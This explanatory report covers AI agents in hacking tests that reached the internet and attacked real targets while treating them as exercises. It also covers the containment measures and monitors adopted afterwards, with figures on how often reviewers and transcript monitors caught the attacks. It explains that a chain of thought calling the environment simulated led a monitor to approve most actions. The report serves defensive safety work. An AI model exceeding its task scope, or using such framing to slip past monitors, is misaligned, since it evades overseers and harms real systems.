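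In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In later tests, the effect of reminders faded quickly, which makes that view look optimistic. But the researchers added those reminders when the model was already close to a harmful action. A limit in the original prompt might have stopped the model from forming the plan.

AISI plans similar changes. It will add detailed network controls to its simulated hacking exercises, require a justification for internet access, and check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It also intends to limit in advance what a misbehaving agent could do, instead of relying on the agent to stay within its task. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' behaviour had begun three days earlier, so it is introducing monitors that can flag or block actions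 during a test.

All this makes testing slower and possibly less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests of unreleased models and some of its higher-risk training. By the end of August the tests had resumed under the new rules, but some of the training remained on hold.

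Live monitoring also has to work on an agent that thinks it is playing a game. Anthropic tested several monitors on transcripts of its three main incidents. Its new monitor for escapes from test environments, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught them. The classifiers that normally prevent people from using Claude for hacking would also have blocked all three incidents, but testers switch them off because they would block legitimate exercises as well.

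The automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests this was because the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the reviewer had instructions to allow. The reviewer may have made much the same mistake as the agent by treating a real attack as part of an exercise.

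Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's chain of thought kept describing the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as allowed. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because the same monitor caught the research model's attack largely thanks to what the model wrote after it noticed the harm. A tester could run the monitor on each transcript with and without the reasoning, and investigate if it flags either version. That would probably catch more attacks, but it would also produce more false alarms and require about twice as much monitoring.
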